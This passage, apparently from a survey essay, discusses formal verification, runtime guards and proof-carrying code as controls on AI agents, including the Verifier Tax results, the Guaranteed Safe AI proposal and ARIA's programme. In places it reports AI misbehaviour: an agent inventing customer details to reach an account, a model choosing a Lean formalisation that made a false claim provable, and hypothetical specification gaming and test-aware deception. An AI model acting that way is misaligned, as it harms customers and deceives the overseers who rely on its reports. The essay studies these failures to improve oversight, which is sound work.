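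The review is necessary because a solver can't detect a misunderstanding. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an unreleased album and writes that band members may download the tracks. A translator could give each user a role and permit anyone whose role is "band member". That rule is well formed, but it lets the members of every other band download her album. Vatsa and colleagues stress that no later check can reveal this error, because every check uses the same notion of a band member as the rule.

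AWS offers a similar service that translates plain English into Cedar and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These warnings catch some mistakes, but they would probably not catch the band.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules for household robots were rarely wrong when they fired, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The rules for self-driving cars prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

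### Blocked steps and unfinished tasks

A guard can stop every forbidden action and the agent can still fail to complete the customer's task. According to the survey, this is the most important result in the field, and it comes from one study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study ran two fairly small open models as agents on a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with 2,970 runs in all. The models were tested with and without a verifier that was given the company's rules and could reject actions. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke no rules while doing it.

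| Agent and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, but the agent completed almost no tasks safely. Agents seldom found a permitted alternative after a rejection. The version with a verifier also included a planning step and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

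These figures don't support the survey's summary that enforcement reduces safe completion. Agents rarely completed tasks safely without the verifier, and adding it left the rate of safe completion unchanged or slightly higher in every row.

The verifier was also not a guard like the one in the email example, because it was the same language model with different instructions, and the software let an action through after three rejections in a row, although this happened in only 28 runs. The 94.1% probably covers only the kinds of violation the verifier looked for, because GPT-OSS-20B used invented or unsupported data, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7% of its runs in the shop. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account.

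An exact rule could stop that. Sah and colleagues propose that software accept only identifiers returned by earlier tool calls in the same session. This guard would need to keep a record of those calls, and an engineer could prove it correct as in the email example. It would make the agents safer but no better at finding a legitimate way to finish.

Agent-C, which the survey describes, enforces rules differently and has done better. It uses a solver while the model is still writing a tool call to steer it towards one that obeys the rules, much as a grammar filter steers a model towards well-formed text. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5 is a far more capable agent than the two small models, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of steering. The GPT-5 result does show that enforcing strict rules doesn't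 have to reduce task completion.

### When the tool is a shell

Many agents, especially those that write software, have access to a shell, a command line on which they can run any program. If the office assistant has a shell, any command might open a confidential file, so a sound guard has to switch to Exposed after the first one. A command might also send data over the network without using the email tool, so the guard has to block every command that could reach the network. With these restrictions the rule still holds, but the agent can do very little.

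A less cautious guard tries to work out what each command does. One of AgentSpec's conditions checks for destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files. But an agent can delete a file in many other ways, such as by writing a short program that doesn't contain "rm". It is mathematically impossible to decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, so any guard must either block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through.

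In a test on code, AgentSpec's rules flagged some harmless programs and missed some faulty ones. The researchers gave an agent 25 kinds of risky instruction, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333, of which the researchers judged 58 harmless. Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 did not contain the intended fault. Most of the other 31 had a weakness that could reveal secrets indirectly, and the rules caught only 3 of the 25 programs of that type.

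Engineers can instead restrict what the shell can reach. If the operating system gives it one folder and no network connection, no command can send the folder's contents out. That claim is simple enough to prove, provided the operating system really isolates the shell. But a coding agent usually has to download software packages and read documentation online. Once it can contact even one outside website, it can put a secret in the address of a page it requests, so the guard must again interpret arbitrary text.

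## The proposal to require proofs for general-purpose AI

The proofs so far each concern one network, one controller or one set of tools. Some researchers want a similar guarantee for AI systems that can attempt almost any task, including systems more capable than people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide such a guarantee. They consider testing inadequate, partly because a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex.

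### Three parts and their grades

In this proposal, a guarantee has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs, as in the ACAS Xu properties, and can't check outcomes such as collisions. The guarantee may cover the AI itself or only a particular output. In the second case, the AI can remain a black box.

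Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges use their intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people made | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
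| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for failing inputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
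| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

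The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another. For example, the proof about the taxiing aircraft used a sound verifier, but its camera images came from a trained generator, which is roughly a level 1 world model.

### Programs that carry their own proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI can do the finding. Take the hot-water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues shielded, without its rule about how long the valve must keep each setting. In the world model, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is shut. The specification is that the 100-litre tank never overflows or runs dry. The tank starts at 50 litres, and an AI submits two things:

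- *Program*: every second, open the valve if the level is below 50 litres, and otherwise shut it.
- *Certificate*: the level always stays between 49 and 52 litres.

The checker considers two cases. If the level is between 49 and 50, the valve is open, so the next level is between 49 and 52. If the level is between 50 and 52, the valve is shut, and the next level is again between 49 and 52. The tank is therefore safe for ever, according to the model. If the AI had claimed a range of 49 to 51, the first case would have failed and the checker would have rejected the program. The check does not depend on how the AI found the program or whether its intentions were good.

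*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces this idea, called proof-carrying code, to George Necula's 1998 thesis and proposes extending it to the physical world. Graphics chips would run only code that carries a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without one. If terrorists used AI to design and spread a virus, these checks would block the attack at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

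Proponents expect that the programs carrying these proofs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. An AI would learn a skill, and other tools would extract the algorithm it learned as ordinary code and prove it correct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which researchers turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program, then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Nobody has come close to extracting everything a large language model can do.

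### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification works on fully specified rules, and that no complete set of rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about proposals that need a model of human biology, noting that about 40% of human RNA is unknown. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a DNA synthesiser that rejects every dangerous sequence, needs a model that relates molecular structure to disease.

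Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε, the chance of a mismatch between the model and reality at each step, is one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is 37%. Raising it to 99% takes an ε of about one in 100,000. A proof cannot establish that ε, because it depends on how well the model matches reality. By the 3/n bound, establishing it would take about 300,000 observed steps without a mismatch. The final guarantee would then be a statistical certificate that holds only for conditions similar to those observed.

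People are especially hard to predict, so the proposal treats their behaviour as a nondeterministic choice. This is sound, but if a chatbot's user might do anything with the answer, almost any practical advice could lead to harm. Narrowing what the user might do again requires a model of people, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. That seems right, but the model might exist only inside the AI's weights, where nobody can audit it. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over informal arguments. However, testing needs fewer explicit assumptions, because a car driven on real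 roads will meet ice even if no engineer thought of it.

### When the world departs from the model

A leaking pipe could drain the hot-water tank despite the proof. Attackers have also broken into formally verified computer systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is to extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that detect tampering.

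Another approach is to compare the world with the model while the system runs. If the valve is shut and the level falls by 3 litres in a second, something outside the model has happened, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system. The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions, and the monitor helps only if it can detect the mismatch before the harm is done.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. But a program's behaviour depends mostly on its code and the processor it runs on, which engineers can describe far more precisely than a patient or an economy.

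### Defining harm

Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs.

A measurable substitute can fail when a capable system optimises for it. If the specification limits the number of reported injuries, the system could satisfy it by preventing people from reporting them. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't solve this, since many sets of preferences fit the same choices.

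Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal goal of some kind. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is easier to write down "the car does not hit anyone" than to define what counts as recognising a pedestrian in a picture. Regulators and the public could also read an explicit specification and dispute it.

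Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Requirements like these could limit what a malicious AI can access, but they would not stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Critics sometimes argue that the halting problem makes safety proofs impossible in principle. No single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

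The property might be "never pays a refund above 50 euros". Suppose a method M could decide this for every program. For any program P and any input x, an engineer could write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P on x and ignore whatever it produces.
2. Pay a refund of 51 euros.

Q breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, because otherwise Q never reaches its second step. M could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. But no method can do that, so M can't exist. For any such method, someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

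The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that pays the requested amount or 50 euros, whichever is less, can be proved never to pay more than 50. A verifier can also reject every program that arrives without a valid proof. This makes it sound but incomplete, since it accepts no unsafe programs but rejects some safe ones. One example, which no shop needs, is a program that searches for a contradiction in the verifier's own rules of proof and pays 51 euros if it finds one. If the rules are consistent, the program never pays, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the rules can't prove this. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro gives the same answer to the halting problem: he and Tegmark want to design systems so that they can be verified, not to verify software in general.

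Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a single evaluation of a neural network. At a fixed precision, the network has finitely many possible inputs and the calculation always finishes, so an exhaustive check would settle any question about its output. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this result concerns only the worst case.

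The theorem does apply to programs that an agent writes and runs in a shell, but a gate could block any that come without a proof.

### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build much of this in a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It originally planned to build a gatekeeper, a system that would let a powerful AI act only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that working examples in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

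ARIA had reserved £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning. In 2025 it cancelled the competition around the deadline for applications, without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA then dropped the next round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can run without it. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

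The programme now aims to produce open-source tools that let many AI agents write proofs and let people audit them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. Some of these projects have closed, but others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. A separate team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

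ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for cybersecurity, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. These teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the results. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the first teams. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

This history supports the objection that guarantees for general-purpose AI may arrive too late. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also expects that a developer who offers verified tools instead of generally capable AI won't be able to compete. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that partial results are useful in themselves, and that each new system should take less work to verify once the specifications and methods exist. ARIA's new plan relies on such partial results.

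### What cheap proofs change

Proofs about software used to take experts years. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Replying to Dickson in 2024, Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. He also predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

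Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. This 1859 conjecture about prime numbers states that infinitely many special points, called zeros, all lie on one line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. People working at seL4's pace of 10,000 lines a year would have needed 1,700 person-years to write it, although lines in different proof languages are only roughly comparable. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

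Earlier that month, another project had used Lean to verify the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), this took 240,000 processor hours and 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines. Proving the hypothesis for all zeros took fewer lines than this partial check. Claude could help find a general argument because one exists, but there may be no short argument for the weights of a large network.

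AI can already produce inexpensive proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines and covered every input up to 64 megabytes, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

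A model that writes these proofs doesn't have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. This makes the verifier, one of the proposal's three parts, much easier to provide for guards, operating systems and other software around an AI model. It helps much less with the other two parts.

### The statement still needs a reader

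A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore lists a correct statement as its first criterion. Experts had already vetted the definition in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

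The release also proves versions of the hypothesis for related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state all the results, and shows that relaxing a strict inequality in two of the related versions would make them false by letting in real zeros off the line.

An AI that writes the statement to be proved can change its meaning without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean,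 but only 60.5% had the right meaning.

Formal models of existing software have the same problem. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of a widely used database program, it mostly reproduced a specification from the research paper on which the program's method is based. The result passed every check but had little to do with the program's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

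Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved and every assumption behind the proof. The main property proved for the 123 libraries came from tests that engineers had already written. It was that the code doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a library with that proof can still return wrong answers.

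Reviewers of the Riemann proof could compare its statement with a definition that mathematicians had agreed on for over a century, but there is no agreed definition of harm to use in a similar check. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA now spends part of its money on tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they are about to approve.
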